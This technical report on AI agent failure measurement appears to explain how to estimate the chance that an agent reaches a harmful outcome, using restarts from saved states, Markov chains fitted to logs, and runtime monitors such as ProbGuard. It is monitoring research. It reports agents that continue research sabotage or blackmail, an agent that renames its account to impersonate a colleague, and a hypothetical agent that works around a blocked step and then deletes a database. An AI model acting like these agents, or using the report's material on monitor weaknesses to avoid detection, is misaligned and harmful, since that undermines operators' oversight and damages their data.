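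Measuring every step with many continuations would be expensive, so an adaptive schedule decided where to spend them:

- **Screening.** Eight continuations from each of a series of anchor points: the start, every fifth step up to step 50, every tenth step after that, and the step before the end.
- **Narrowing.** Where the success rate differed by at least 0.25 between neighbouring anchors, eight more from the midpoint, and so on, to narrow the drop down to a single step if possible.
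- **Confirming.** Up to 32 on each side of the largest drop.
- **Certifying.** Up to 24 at points where no continuation had succeeded, to find the point of no return.
- **Testing labels.** At least 16 on each side of the steps that AI judges had marked as the first mistake.

This took 331 continuations per failed run for the main agent, or 15,576 in total.

The point of no return here is the earliest measured step from which the 95% upper limit on V stays below 0.15. A step meets this condition if none of its 24 continuations succeeds, which would happen only 2% of the time if V were 0.15. All 47 failed runs of the main agent had such a point. In two of them it was step 0, before the agent had done anything, so the task was harder for this agent than its first eight runs had suggested.

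| | Main agent (Qwen3.6-27B) | Second agent (Qwen3.5-9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs that succeeded | 68% | 34% |
| Runs that replayed exactly | 74% | 72% |
| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Continuations per failed run | 331 | 345 |
| Continuations that ran out of steps | 31% | 58% |
| Sudden / gradual losses | 17 / 30 | 20 / 40 |
| Judges' labels with no measured drop | 66% | 63% |
| Estimated success without / with restarts | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.50 |

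The second agent's results are weaker evidence about its decisions because so many of its continuations ran out of steps. Part of the apparent decline in its chance of success came from having too few steps left. When Shen and colleagues gave restarted agents the full 100 steps again, the largest drop came later in all ten of the second agent's runs that they checked, compared with four of ten for the main agent.

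### Sudden and gradual losses

In the study, a loss counts as a "cliff" if the largest single drop makes up at least half of the total fall in V, after smoothing the curve so that it never rises, and as "erosion" otherwise. In one sudden failure, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent, having decided that the bug was in a different part of the code, ran a harmless file search. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. In one gradual failure, the success rate was 6 in 8 at step 5 and fell gradually over the next twenty or so steps while the agent pursued a wrong explanation.

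For the main agent, the largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, so checking only the edits would usually miss it. The point of no return came a median of 2 steps later in sudden failures and 13 steps later in gradual ones. In nine of the second agent's runs, the largest drop came at the last step, when the agent submitted its work or ran out of steps while it still had a chance of success.

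These locations are approximate. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full schedule found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. In four of the main agent's runs, the largest drop came after the certified point of no return, when V was already low. Selecting failed runs also guarantees a drop somewhere, because V has to reach 0 by the end, even if the agent made a reasonable choice and was only unlucky.

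Four OpenAI models, used as judges, read each failed run and marked the first mistake. For 66% of their labels on the main agent's runs, the success rate did not fall at the marked step. With 16 continuations before and 16 after the step, this is good evidence against large drops but not against small ones. A true fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would be missed about a third of the time, and a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 only about 3% of the time. The judges often marked the point where the agent stated or acted on a wrong idea, after its chances had already fallen. Two of them also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human engineer marked a mistake in only one of ten successful runs, but the success rate did not fall at five of the ten human labels that the study tested.

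### What a restart gains

An agent can also restart the task with its remaining steps. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which restarting would raise the estimated chance of success by at least 0.10. They calculate that restarting the main agent there would raise its success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. This assumes that the method never restarts a run that would have succeeded, which they could not check because they measured curves only for failed runs. Restarting at the steps the judges labeled lowered the estimated success rate by 0.03 to 0.08.

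They then ran the agent eight more times from the restart point of each of the 30 failed runs that had one. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. But 13 of the 30 restart points were at step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so any apparent advantage there is noise. New runs from those 13 points succeeded 26% of the time, against an estimated 27% for continuing. The benefit came entirely from the other 17, where the agent had already taken some steps. New runs from those points succeeded 49% of the time, against an estimated 25% for continuing.

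The gain looks much smaller across a whole benchmark. Only 21 of the 150 tasks were affected, so a gain of 0.13 on them adds less than two percentage points overall if restarts don't help elsewhere. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a monitor to stop runs of the same model that were likely to fail. Restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Failed attempts can contain useful edits, so they also tested a guided restart, which raised the share to 71.8%.

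### Recoverable by whom

Like q, a point of no return measured from V applies only to one agent with one budget. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) instead defines a web agent's state as recoverable if any sequence of actions could complete the task within the remaining budget. In a predictable environment, a run that enters an unrecoverable state can never return to a recoverable one, whereas V can rise again after falling. In one of the main agent's runs, the success rate rose from 2 in 8 at step 60 to 8 in 8 at step 70.

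Another definition requires only one successful continuation. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarts failed reasoning from the last valid step and finds at least one correct answer in more than 20% of cases. This shows that those failures were avoidable, but the percentage depends on the number of attempts. If each continuation had a 5% chance of success, 20 of them would include at least one success 64% of the time.

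### Harmful acts and the cost of rare ones

Restart studies of harmful acts are closer to the committor that matters for safety. Macar and colleagues took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. The state is only text, so they could restore it exactly. The share of continuations that end in blackmail is a committor, with blackmail as the failure set and every other response as the second set. Sentences that formed a plan affected the decision more than statements about self-preservation, which had almost no effect. Because every trace ended in blackmail, the results don't show how often a model reaches these states.

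UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, placed Claude models partway through attempts to sabotage research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. No model started sabotage unprompted. UK AISI considers the continuation results less direct evidence, because these situations may never arise in real use. Each percentage pools many prepared histories, so it is not the value of q for any single state.

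Measuring a small q takes many continuations. The standard error as a fraction of q is √((1−q)/(qK)), so bringing it down to 10% requires

K = 100 (1−q)/q,

which means waiting for about 100 failures. In the four-state example, that is about 390 continuations from C, but 8,800 from W, where the agent is working around a blocked step and q is 1/89. If q were one in a million, it would be about 100 million.

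Continuations are short because they can stop at the safe set. From W, the agent deletes data or returns to normal work after 1.2 steps on average, so 8,800 continuations take about 10,400 steps, about as many as a hundred runs of 100 steps. Continuations that measure a prefix value must run until the task ends. If the agent had to do 20 steps of normal work before it counted as safe, the 8,800 continuations would take about 200,000 steps. For much rarer failures, splitting reduces the number of steps needed by copying the runs that have come closer to failure.

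## Fitting a Markov chain to agent traces

Restarting an agent thousands of times takes a lot of compute, but anyone who runs an agent regularly already has logs of its behaviour. A Markov chain fitted to these logs estimates q for every intermediate state at once, without new runs. The method treats the label on the agent's current step as if it were a Markov state, so the quality of the labels limits the accuracy of the estimates.

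### From counts to committors

The basic procedure is short:

1. Give every logged step one of a small number of labels, and decide which labels belong to the safe set and the failure set.
2. Count how often each label directly follows each other label.
3. Divide each count by the total number of transitions out of the same label. This estimates P(x,y).
4. Solve the linear equations for q.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) counts transitions this way in 347 logged tasks, with steps labeled by activity, such as planning, exploring, executing and verifying. An executing step led to another executing step 68.0% of the time and to a verifying step only 2.1%. Long stretches under one label do not by themselves affect q, because q depends only on where the agent goes when it leaves that label.

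For the last step of the procedure, let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the intermediate states, and let R be the column of their one-step chances of failing. The safe set contributes nothing because q is 0 there, so the averaging equation becomes q = Qq + R, and hence

q = (I − Q)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives this as a standard result about absorbing chains, in which every run eventually reaches an end state and stays there. Each entry of (I − Q)⁻¹ is the expected number of steps that a run from one intermediate state spends in another before the excursion ends. The formula multiplies these visits by the chance of failing on each one.

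In the four-state example, the intermediate states are W (working around a block) and C (holding a credential). The rows of Q are (0.10, 0.05) and (0.20, 0), and R is (0, 0.20). Inverting I − Q gives:

| Starting state | Expected steps in W | Expected steps in C |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1/0.89 ≈ 1.124 | 0.05/0.89 ≈ 0.056 |
| C | 0.20/0.89 ≈ 0.225 | 0.90/0.89 ≈ 1.011 |

The agent can fail directly only from C, with probability 0.20. Multiplying the last column by 0.20 gives q(W) = 1/89 and q(C) = 18/89, as before.

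In this example, a chain fitted to logged excursions from W estimates q(W) about as precisely as counting how many of them ended in deletion, because fitting a chain adds no failures to a log that contains few. The chain's advantage comes from combining data from different sources. With 3,800 steps from W in ordinary logs and 800 steps from C in a sandbox, the standard error would be about 10% of q(W). Restarting the agent from W took about 10,400 steps to reach the same precision.

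### Transitions that nobody has seen

If the log contains no transition from C to F, the estimated probability of that transition is 0, and so are q(C) and q(W). The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, may not reveal this problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2009) points out that a transition with an estimated probability of 0 never appears in data simulated from the fitted chain.

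Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, calculate how many runs are enough to see every transition. They fit chains to twelve public collections of agent runs, mostly using the type of message or tool call as the label. If there are r transitions and each occurs in at least a fraction p of runs, then

(1/p) ln(r/0.05)

independent runs give at least a 95% chance of seeing all of them. For SWE-agent, a coding agent with 51 transitions in their chain, this is 693 runs if the rarest transition occurs in 1% of runs. If it occurs in one run in 10,000, the formula gives about 69,000. Cho and colleagues also drop most transitions that appear only once. This keeps a summary of ordinary behaviour compact, but it could delete the only recorded route to a serious failure.

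The usual remedy for unseen transitions is smoothing, which adds a constant β to every count. If the log contains n transitions out of a state, k possible next states, and c transitions to one of them, the smoothed estimate is

(c + β)/(n + kβ).

Adding 1 to each count (β = 1) is called Laplace smoothing. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) explains that this is useful because, under a common measure of prediction error, assigning probability 0 to something that can happen makes the error infinite. But when a transition is very rare, the added 1 may affect the estimate much more than the data does. The table assumes ten possible next states and a failure whose true probability is 1 in 10,000 per step.

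| Logged steps from the state | Chance of seeing no failure | Average estimate after adding 1 | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.92% | 92 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.11% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.020% | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | below 0.01% | 0.011% | 1.1 |

If a state has 1,000 logged steps and no failures, its smoothed estimate is 1/1,010, whether failure from that state is impossible or just hasn't been observed. A state with only 100 logged steps and no failures would get 1/110 and look about nine times as dangerous, just because the agent went there less often.

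These errors carry over into q. Suppose a log has 100 steps from W and 5 from C, and its frequencies exactly match the true probabilities. The raw counts give the correct q(W) of 1.1%. Adding 1 to all four counts in each row raises the estimate to 2.7%, and two fifths of that comes from a direct transition from W to F, which cannot happen.

A smaller β reduces the distortion, but if the failure never occurs in the traces, the estimate still depends mainly on β. For rare harmful acts, it is safer to leave the failure counts unsmoothed and calculate q twice, once with the observed failure frequency and once with an upper limit on it. For example, after 1,000 steps without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per step is about 0.3%.

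### Checking whether the chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, from April 2026, combines labelling, counting and tests of fit in a procedure called TraceToChain. It describes each step by features such as the tool used, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. Ward clustering then starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. TraceToChain chooses the number of groups by checking how much closer each step is to its own group than to the next nearest one, and uses the groups as the intermediate states. It then adds 1 to each count and calculates the outcome probabilities with the same matrix inverse as above.

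Two tests decide whether to accept the chain. The first compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last *two* states. A second-order chain has more parameters and therefore fits at least as well, so the test, based on the Akaike information criterion, penalises the extra parameters. It prefers the first-order chain if

−2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁) > 0,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. The second test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts.

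Both tests are necessary. On 15 simulated collections of runs from a second-order chain, the timing test rejected none and the order test rejected all. On 30 collections from a first-order chain, the combined procedure accepted every one. Passing the timing test gives little information about q, because it uses only successful runs. If an agent has one intermediate state and leaves it with probability 0.1 at each step, successful runs have the same distribution of lengths whether 1% or 50% of all runs fail.

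TraceToChain also calculates 95% intervals for the transition probabilities in two ways, by using a Bayesian model of the counts in each row and by refitting the chain to resampled runs. The typical interval was about 0.1 wide with either method, which is too wide to help much with failures that happen once in a thousand steps.

The main validation used seven simulated systems meant to resemble agent designs such as ReAct and AutoGPT. For each system, the study generated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half and tested it on the rest. The predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by each step, up to step 50, differed by at most 0.053. All the runs came from a true Markov chain with some noise added, so the result shows that the procedure can recover such a chain, not that real agents behave like one. The study left validation on raw traces from SWE-bench and τ-bench, a test of customer-service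 agents, for future work. An error of 0.053 may be acceptable for common task failures, but it is nearly five times the committor of W.

Real agents may well fail the order test. Cho and colleagues found that knowing SWE-agent's last two steps, instead of only the last one, reduced the uncertainty about its next step from 1.06 to 0.80 bits, so a label for the current step alone leaves out relevant history.

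### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues build ProbGuard's states from experts' hand-written safety rules instead of by clustering. The rules contain predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "the stove is on" or "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of truth values is a state. Experts also specify which transitions are possible, and ProbGuard's smoothing adds 1 only to the counts of those transitions. In the example with 105 logged steps, this would lower the smoothed q(W) from 2.7% to 1.7%. But a transition the experts wrongly rule out gets probability 0, even if it appears in the log.

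Some rules require memory of earlier steps. For example, a car approaching a stop line at a yellow light may have ten seconds to stop, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. A car with nine seconds left is then in a different state from one with half a second left.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that it will never enter an unsafe state. It raises an alarm if this probability falls below a threshold θ. Returning to normal work does not end the calculation, so the probability differs from one minus the committor with a safe set. In the four-state example, where the chance of ever failing is 1, ProbGuard's probability would be 0 even during normal work. In a chain where tasks end, it equals one minus a committor whose second set contains the states where the task ended without a violation. That committor includes the risk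 from all later excursions in the task, so it can be high even when the current excursion is very unlikely to lead to a violation.

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that does not rely on a language model. ProbGuard learned a chain from 30 runs for each of seven scenarios and gave some warning before every violation. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds but was under a second in three scenarios. At θ = 0.7, the longest average warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run. The false-alarm rate was already 75% at θ = 0.5.

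For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues dropped smoothing and used raw transition frequencies. The car stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and transitions between states had probabilities below 1 in 100,000. A formal guarantee would have required an impractical number of runs with smoothing. Raw frequencies would need 185 to 1,016 runs to keep the error in the predicted probability below 0.1 with 95% confidence, but they assign zero probability to unseen transitions. The study used 30 runs, far fewer than either approach requires.

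The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When the estimated chance of staying safe fell below θ, ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
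| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of the baseline. Halting at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed only about one task in ten.

The halting results also give a rough check on ProbGuard's probabilities. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard halts a run only if it estimates the chance of harm to be above 70%. Compared with no monitor, this setting lowered the share of unsafe runs by 11.5 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by 10.4 points. If no run counts as both unsafe and completed, only about half of the halted runs would have become unsafe. The estimates of harm therefore seem too high, although this comparison doesn't account for chance differences between the sets of runs.

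### Pooled tasks and missing causes

A chain fitted to several kinds of task can give a committor that is right on average but wrong for each kind. Suppose that on hard tasks an agent goes from W to C 10% of the time and from C to F 40% of the time. On easy tasks the figures are 1% and 2%. In both cases, the agent otherwise returns to S. Then q(W) is 4% on hard tasks and 0.02% on easy ones. If both kinds of task contribute equal numbers of steps from W, the pooled chain gives 2% for both. An alarm set at 1% would then go off whenever an agent reached W on an easy task, and one set at 3% would never go off in W, even on hard tasks.

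Task difficulty affects agents unequally. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents on simulated websites that record the exact state after every action. When the number of misleading near-matches rose from one to three, four agents lost 26% to 49% of their success at finding the right item, and the other two lost about 10%. Fitting a separate chain for each agent and kind of task avoids mixing them, but leaves fewer observations of each transition.

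Long runs also carry more weight in the pooled counts because they contribute more transitions. Cho and colleagues found two groups of failed SWE-agent runs. Runs stuck in editing loops lasted about 99 steps, and runs that gave up early lasted about 29. A stuck run therefore adds more than three times as many transitions as one that gave up early.

More data doesn't help if the state labels omit the cause of the failure. Cho and colleagues tested ProbGuard's method without hand-written predicates, using only the agent's current activity as the state. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random failed run above a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Across five datasets, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, even though they kept the best of 20 settings for each dataset and reversed the scores if that helped. On SWE-agent it was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for a classifier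 that also used details such as message lengths and error rates. The outcome labels in the SWE-agent dataset record task success or failure, not harm.

Many causes of failure do not show up in the type of tool call. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace 95 failed runs back to their first relevant fault. In 71 of them, the fault was in the agents' goals, plans, evidence or memory. The paper describes an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for an answer for the remaining 81 turns. A label such as "waiting for a reply" would put this agent in the same state as one that had messaged the right person, so the fitted chain would give both the same q.

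## Choosing a state when behaviour depends on the whole history

A complete description of the state exists, but an agent almost never enters the same complete state twice, so there are almost no repeat visits to count. A usable state must include less detail than the complete description but more than a short label.

### The complete state

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend only on its context, the text it can currently read. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) shows that any such model is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are sequences of tokens. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the context holds at most K, there are T^K full-length states. For T = 50,000 and K = 100,000, T^K has about 470,000 digits. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that only a small share of these sequences are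 meaningful, but even those far outnumber the steps in any log.

As with restarts, the agent's complete state includes its files, running programs, stored memory and remaining budget as well as its history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of the history and the database separately. They froze agents just after a database write in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They then changed the message that reported the result, the database itself, or both, and had a model continue the task. The table gives the share of tasks completed, pooled over two models.

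| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Database lacks the change | 28% | 45% |
| Database has the change | 49% | 38% |

Only the history changes across a row, and only the database changes down a column. Both affect what happens next, so neither is a Markov state on its own.

Software that shortens or tidies an agent's history can therefore change q without changing any files. In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 saved states in which an agent had stored a wrong value. When they rewrote the history to show the agent storing the right value, the model that took over got 44% of the next few items right, down from 50%. With a truthful note about the error, it got 66% right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length.

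Complete states do not recur even when an agent repeats a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that runs of the same task diverged within the first 1% of their length. One agent's runs typically first differed at token 5, or at token 56 with the sampling temperature set to zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and failed, while the other continued with "Let me check" and fixed the bug.

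If each state of the chain were a complete context, almost every state would have only one observed transition out of it. The estimate of q would then be 1 at nearly every step of an excursion that failed and 0 at nearly every step of one that recovered, so it would only repeat the outcomes already in the log.

### How memory comes back

*Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026) reviews the same difficulty in chemistry. A simulation that tracks every atom's position and velocity is Markov by construction. Researchers usually analyse a few distances or angles instead, which depend on atoms left out of the analysis. The past then helps to predict the future because it gives information about those atoms. Sorting states into a few groups has the same effect, even when the underlying variables are well chosen.

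A short label for the state can omit the agent's past mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors tended to have the same structure as the old ones. Two agents labelled "editing a file" may therefore have different values of q if one has three failed attempts in its context.

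Successful recoveries may matter too, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors by computer-using agents, of which the agents corrected 725 without help. After one recovery, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. An earlier recovery in the context may help with the next one. A gap could also appear without any such effect, because some types of error are probably easier to correct than others, and an error that follows a corrected error of its own type is more likely to be an easy one.

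### Two kinds of excursion

In the four-state agent, a state label can omit history that affects the chance of failure. Suppose that in half of its excursions, chosen at random, the agent wrongly writes in its plan that the database is a disposable test copy. The note stays in its context until it returns to normal work (S). It has no effect while the agent is working around a blocked step (W), but it makes deletion (F) much more likely once the agent holds the credential (C).

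| Excursion | C to S | C to W | C to F | q(C) | q(W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the note | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.384 | 0.021 |
| Without the note | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Merged | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.202 | 0.011 |

If f is the chance of going directly from C to F, then q(C) = f + 0.20 q(W). As before, q(W) = q(C)/18, so q(C) = (90/89) f. Both kinds of excursion visit C equally often, so a log that records only the four labels has the average frequencies in the last row, and the fitted chain still gives q(C) = 18/89.

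An agent in C has about a 38% chance of deleting data before it returns to normal work if its plan contains the note, and about a 2% chance if it doesn't. The merged value of one in five matches neither case, and it is a correct average only while half of the excursions have the note. If a new system prompt raised that share to 90%, the average q(C) would be 0.35, and if the share fell to 10%, it would be 0.06. The value from the old logs would then be wrong, even though each kind of excursion still behaved as before.

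### Does history improve prediction?

One test is to add earlier steps to the state and see whether predictions improve on runs not used for fitting. TraceToChain's order test is a simple version that adds one earlier state.

In the example, this test would find no memory, however many earlier labels we added. The agent goes from C back to W with probability 0.20 whether or not it has the note, so the labels before the end of an excursion don't indicate which kind it is. The four labels form an exact Markov chain with the merged probabilities. A description can therefore pass a test for memory and still omit the main cause of failure.

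The test works when the omitted cause also affects something the log records. Suppose that an agent in C can stay there for several steps but never goes back to W. In half of the excursions, the agent acts quickly: at each step it fails with probability 0.40, returns to S with probability 0.40 and stays in C with probability 0.20. In the other half, it acts slowly, failing with probability 0.01, returning to S with probability 0.09 and staying in C with probability 0.90. The true q is 0.5 for quick excursions and 0.1 for slow ones.

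In the merged log, the chance of failing at the next step is 20.5% when the agent has just entered C, 8.1% after one step in C, 2.8% after two and 1.0% after five. The risk per step is constant within each kind of excursion, but it falls in the merged log because the quick excursions end sooner, so those that remain are mostly slow. Adding the number of steps spent in C to the state would improve the predictions and reveal the problem.

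### Does q depend on the time step?

Another test fits q using transitions over several different gaps. Let σ be the first step at which a run is in either the safe set or the failure set. For a Markov chain, Weare and Dinner give the condition

q(x) = average of q at step min(τ, σ), over runs that start from x,

which holds for every gap τ. If the fitted q changes with τ, the description has memory. In the quick-and-slow example, it does:

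| Gap τ | Fitted q(C) |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.30 |
| 5 steps | 0.19 |
| 20 steps | 0.15 |

A fit to single steps gives every excursion the same weight, so q is the average chance of failure for an agent that has just entered C. A fit with a long gap gives slow excursions more weight, because it weights every step in C equally and slow excursions contribute eight times as many steps.

The minimum in the condition means that each run stops as soon as it reaches either set. Without this rule, a long gap includes later excursions. In the original four-state chain, which has no memory, comparing states 100 steps apart without stopping would give a q(W) of about 2.2%, twice the true value. Stopping removes this error, but the same log still contains fewer independent stretches when the gap is longer.

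Banushkina and Krivov (2025), in *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories for Rare Event Dynamics*, apply a similar check directly to predictions. They take all moments when the predicted q has a given value and calculate its average change over 1, 2, 4 and more steps, with stopping. For a true committor, the average change is zero at every value of q and over any number of steps. They consider this much stricter than checking calibration, which is whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A classifier can calibrate almost any poor score by learning how often each value leads to failure. But the merged q for the four-state agent passes even the stricter check, because the labels contain no information about the note.

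### Do equal predictions give equal outcomes?

We can detect the note's effect by restarting the agent from saved states with the same predicted q and comparing the results. This works only if each restart restores the full context, including the plan. Chemists test a proposed measure of progress in the same way. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026), on how salt crystals form, selected 100 configurations with a predicted committor between 0.45 and 0.55 and ran 20 simulations from each. The measured committors clustered near one half, as they should. Their average alone would not have been enough because, as Ma and Li note, committors spread evenly between 0 and 1 also average one half.

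Some spread is inevitable with only 20 continuations per state. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an S$_N$2 reaction* (2020) treats the observed spread as a combination of real differences and binomial noise. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates, each from K continuations, the variance of the true values is

(K s² − m(1 − m)) / (K − 1).

If every state in C really had q = 0.202, estimates from 20 continuations would have a standard deviation of 0.09. With the two kinds of excursion, their standard deviation would be 0.20. The formula then recovers the true standard deviation of 0.18. A histogram would show two groups, one with about 8 failures in 20 continuations and the other usually with none.

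Two continuations per state are enough to detect differences in q if there are many saved states. In the example, both would fail 7.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% if q were the same in every state. Zhao (2026) applies this idea to whole tasks in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao proves that success can decline with task length in the same way whether an agent's risk of failing falls during a task or stays constant but differs between tasks. One run per task therefore can't distinguish these cases, although several analysts had concluded from the decline that the risk falls. Repeated runs can distinguish them, under assumptions that include independence between runs of the same task.

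Zhao applied this to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In one release, the results for five leading models were evidence against the hypothesis that risk never rises on average. In the other, the answer depended on how METR obtained the human completion times. Zhao also warns that runs launched together may share faults in the surrounding software, which makes their outcomes agree and can look like a hidden difference between tasks. Continuations from a saved agent state have the same problem, so it is better to spread them over separate batches.

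### Putting the history back

The simplest remedy is to use the last several steps as the state. Weare and Dinner call this delay embedding, and it works if the window is long enough to reveal whatever the current step leaves out. But the number of states grows quickly with the length of the window. With 10 possible labels per step, a five-step window has 100,000 possible values. Runs of the same task also diverge quickly. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared action sequences across ten runs of each task and found that, for a Llama-based agent, agreement between pairs of runs fell from 0.38 at the first step to 0.13 at the third. A short window will also miss a note that the agent wrote 200 steps ago and can still read.

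A different remedy is to limit what the *agent* can read, which changes the agent as well as its description. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) kept only the most recent turns in a model's context, so that the context contained fewer of the model's past errors, and performance improved significantly. The task never required information from earlier turns, but real work usually does.

Summary features can cover a whole run without recording every step. They might include the number of refused commands so far, the access the agent holds, and whether its plan calls the database a test copy. If a program detected that last feature correctly nine times out of ten for both kinds of excursion, C would split into one state with an average q of 0.35 and another with 0.06. Wang and colleagues built a monitor for restarting coding agents that combined recent steps with an overview of the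 run so far. They found that the monitor's decisions to stop a run depended much more on the agent's behaviour than on the problem description.

A recurrent network learns its own summary of the history and updates it after every step. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system for predicting agent failures, found that the event history contained information missing from the current event. It compared a recurrent network with a simpler model that averages the text of all steps so far and ignores their order. At a prediction horizon of 3, the recurrent network scored about 6 percentage points higher on two benchmarks. At horizons of 16 or more, the simpler model did as well or better. Order seems to matter most when failure is close, so a simple average is worth trying before a more complicated model. The language model's internal activations are another learned summary of its context.

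Banushkina and Krivov build the history into the estimate of q. Their method starts with q = 0 in the first set, 1 in the second and 0.5 everywhere else. It then repeatedly picks a measured variable and a time delay at random, and corrects q with a small polynomial in the earlier values of that variable and of q. It chooses each polynomial so that q at each moment is as close as possible to q at the next. Using one type of blood measurement from 728,471 hospital admissions, the method estimated the chance that a patient would develop severe kidney injury during the stay. Predicted and observed probabilities agreed well, and the results were significantly worse without the history. But the method gives values only for moments in its data, so an operator would have to repeat the calculation for every new agent run.

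Weare and Dinner also describe a way to keep the short state and correct the equations instead. The method estimates from the data how much the state at several earlier times still affects the next transition, and adds these effects as extra terms. In a small peptide that switches between two helical shapes, this reduced the time gap needed for accurate results by a factor of about ten. The method can only correct for history that affects the recorded variables, so it would not detect the note in the four-state example either.

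### What survives without the Markov property

The probability of failing before returning to safety, given everything recorded so far, is well defined for any random process. Until the run fails or returns to safety, this probability equals its expected value after the next step, because it is an average over everything that might be recorded next. A model that reads the history can therefore estimate a valid probability even when no short label is a Markov state.

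| Result | Without the Markov property |
|---|---|
| Estimating q by restarting from a complete saved state | Holds |
| No expected change in q, given the whole record | Holds |
| Linear equations for q over short labels | Generally fail |
| One fixed q for each label | Becomes an average that depends on the mix of histories |
| Time spent and net flow, measured in observed transitions | Hold |
| The same quantities calculated from q and the backward committor | Generally fail |

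The last row fails because transition path theory multiplies the chance that a run came from the safe set by the chance that it will reach failure next. This assumes that the past and the future are independent once we know the present state. For example, half of the visits to the label "changing database settings" might come from agents going from normal work to a deletion, and half from agents returning to normal work after one. The average q and the average backward committor are then both 0.5, so the theory gives a quarter as the share of visits on the way from normal work to a deletion, when the true share is half.

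*Non-Markovianity increases transition path probability* (Brünig, Dalton and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in physics. For a particle without inertia or memory, in equilibrium between two states, the chance that it is currently crossing in either direction is 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. Researchers have treated a maximum close to 1/2 as a sign of a good measure of progress. As a simulated particle's memory grew longer, however, the maximum first fell below 1/2, then rose past 1/2 towards 1. The protein α3D has a maximum close to 1/2 when researchers track its native contacts, yet it folds much faster than a model without memory predicts.

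In the database example, every visit belongs to a crossing in one direction or the other, so the true chance is 1, while the formula gives 1/2. The formula also assumes that the process looks the same forwards and backwards in time, so when that assumption fails, the chance can exceed 1/2 even for an agent without memory. If an operator restarts a failed agent directly in normal work, for example, every excursion begins in the safe set, and the chance of being on the way to failure is q.

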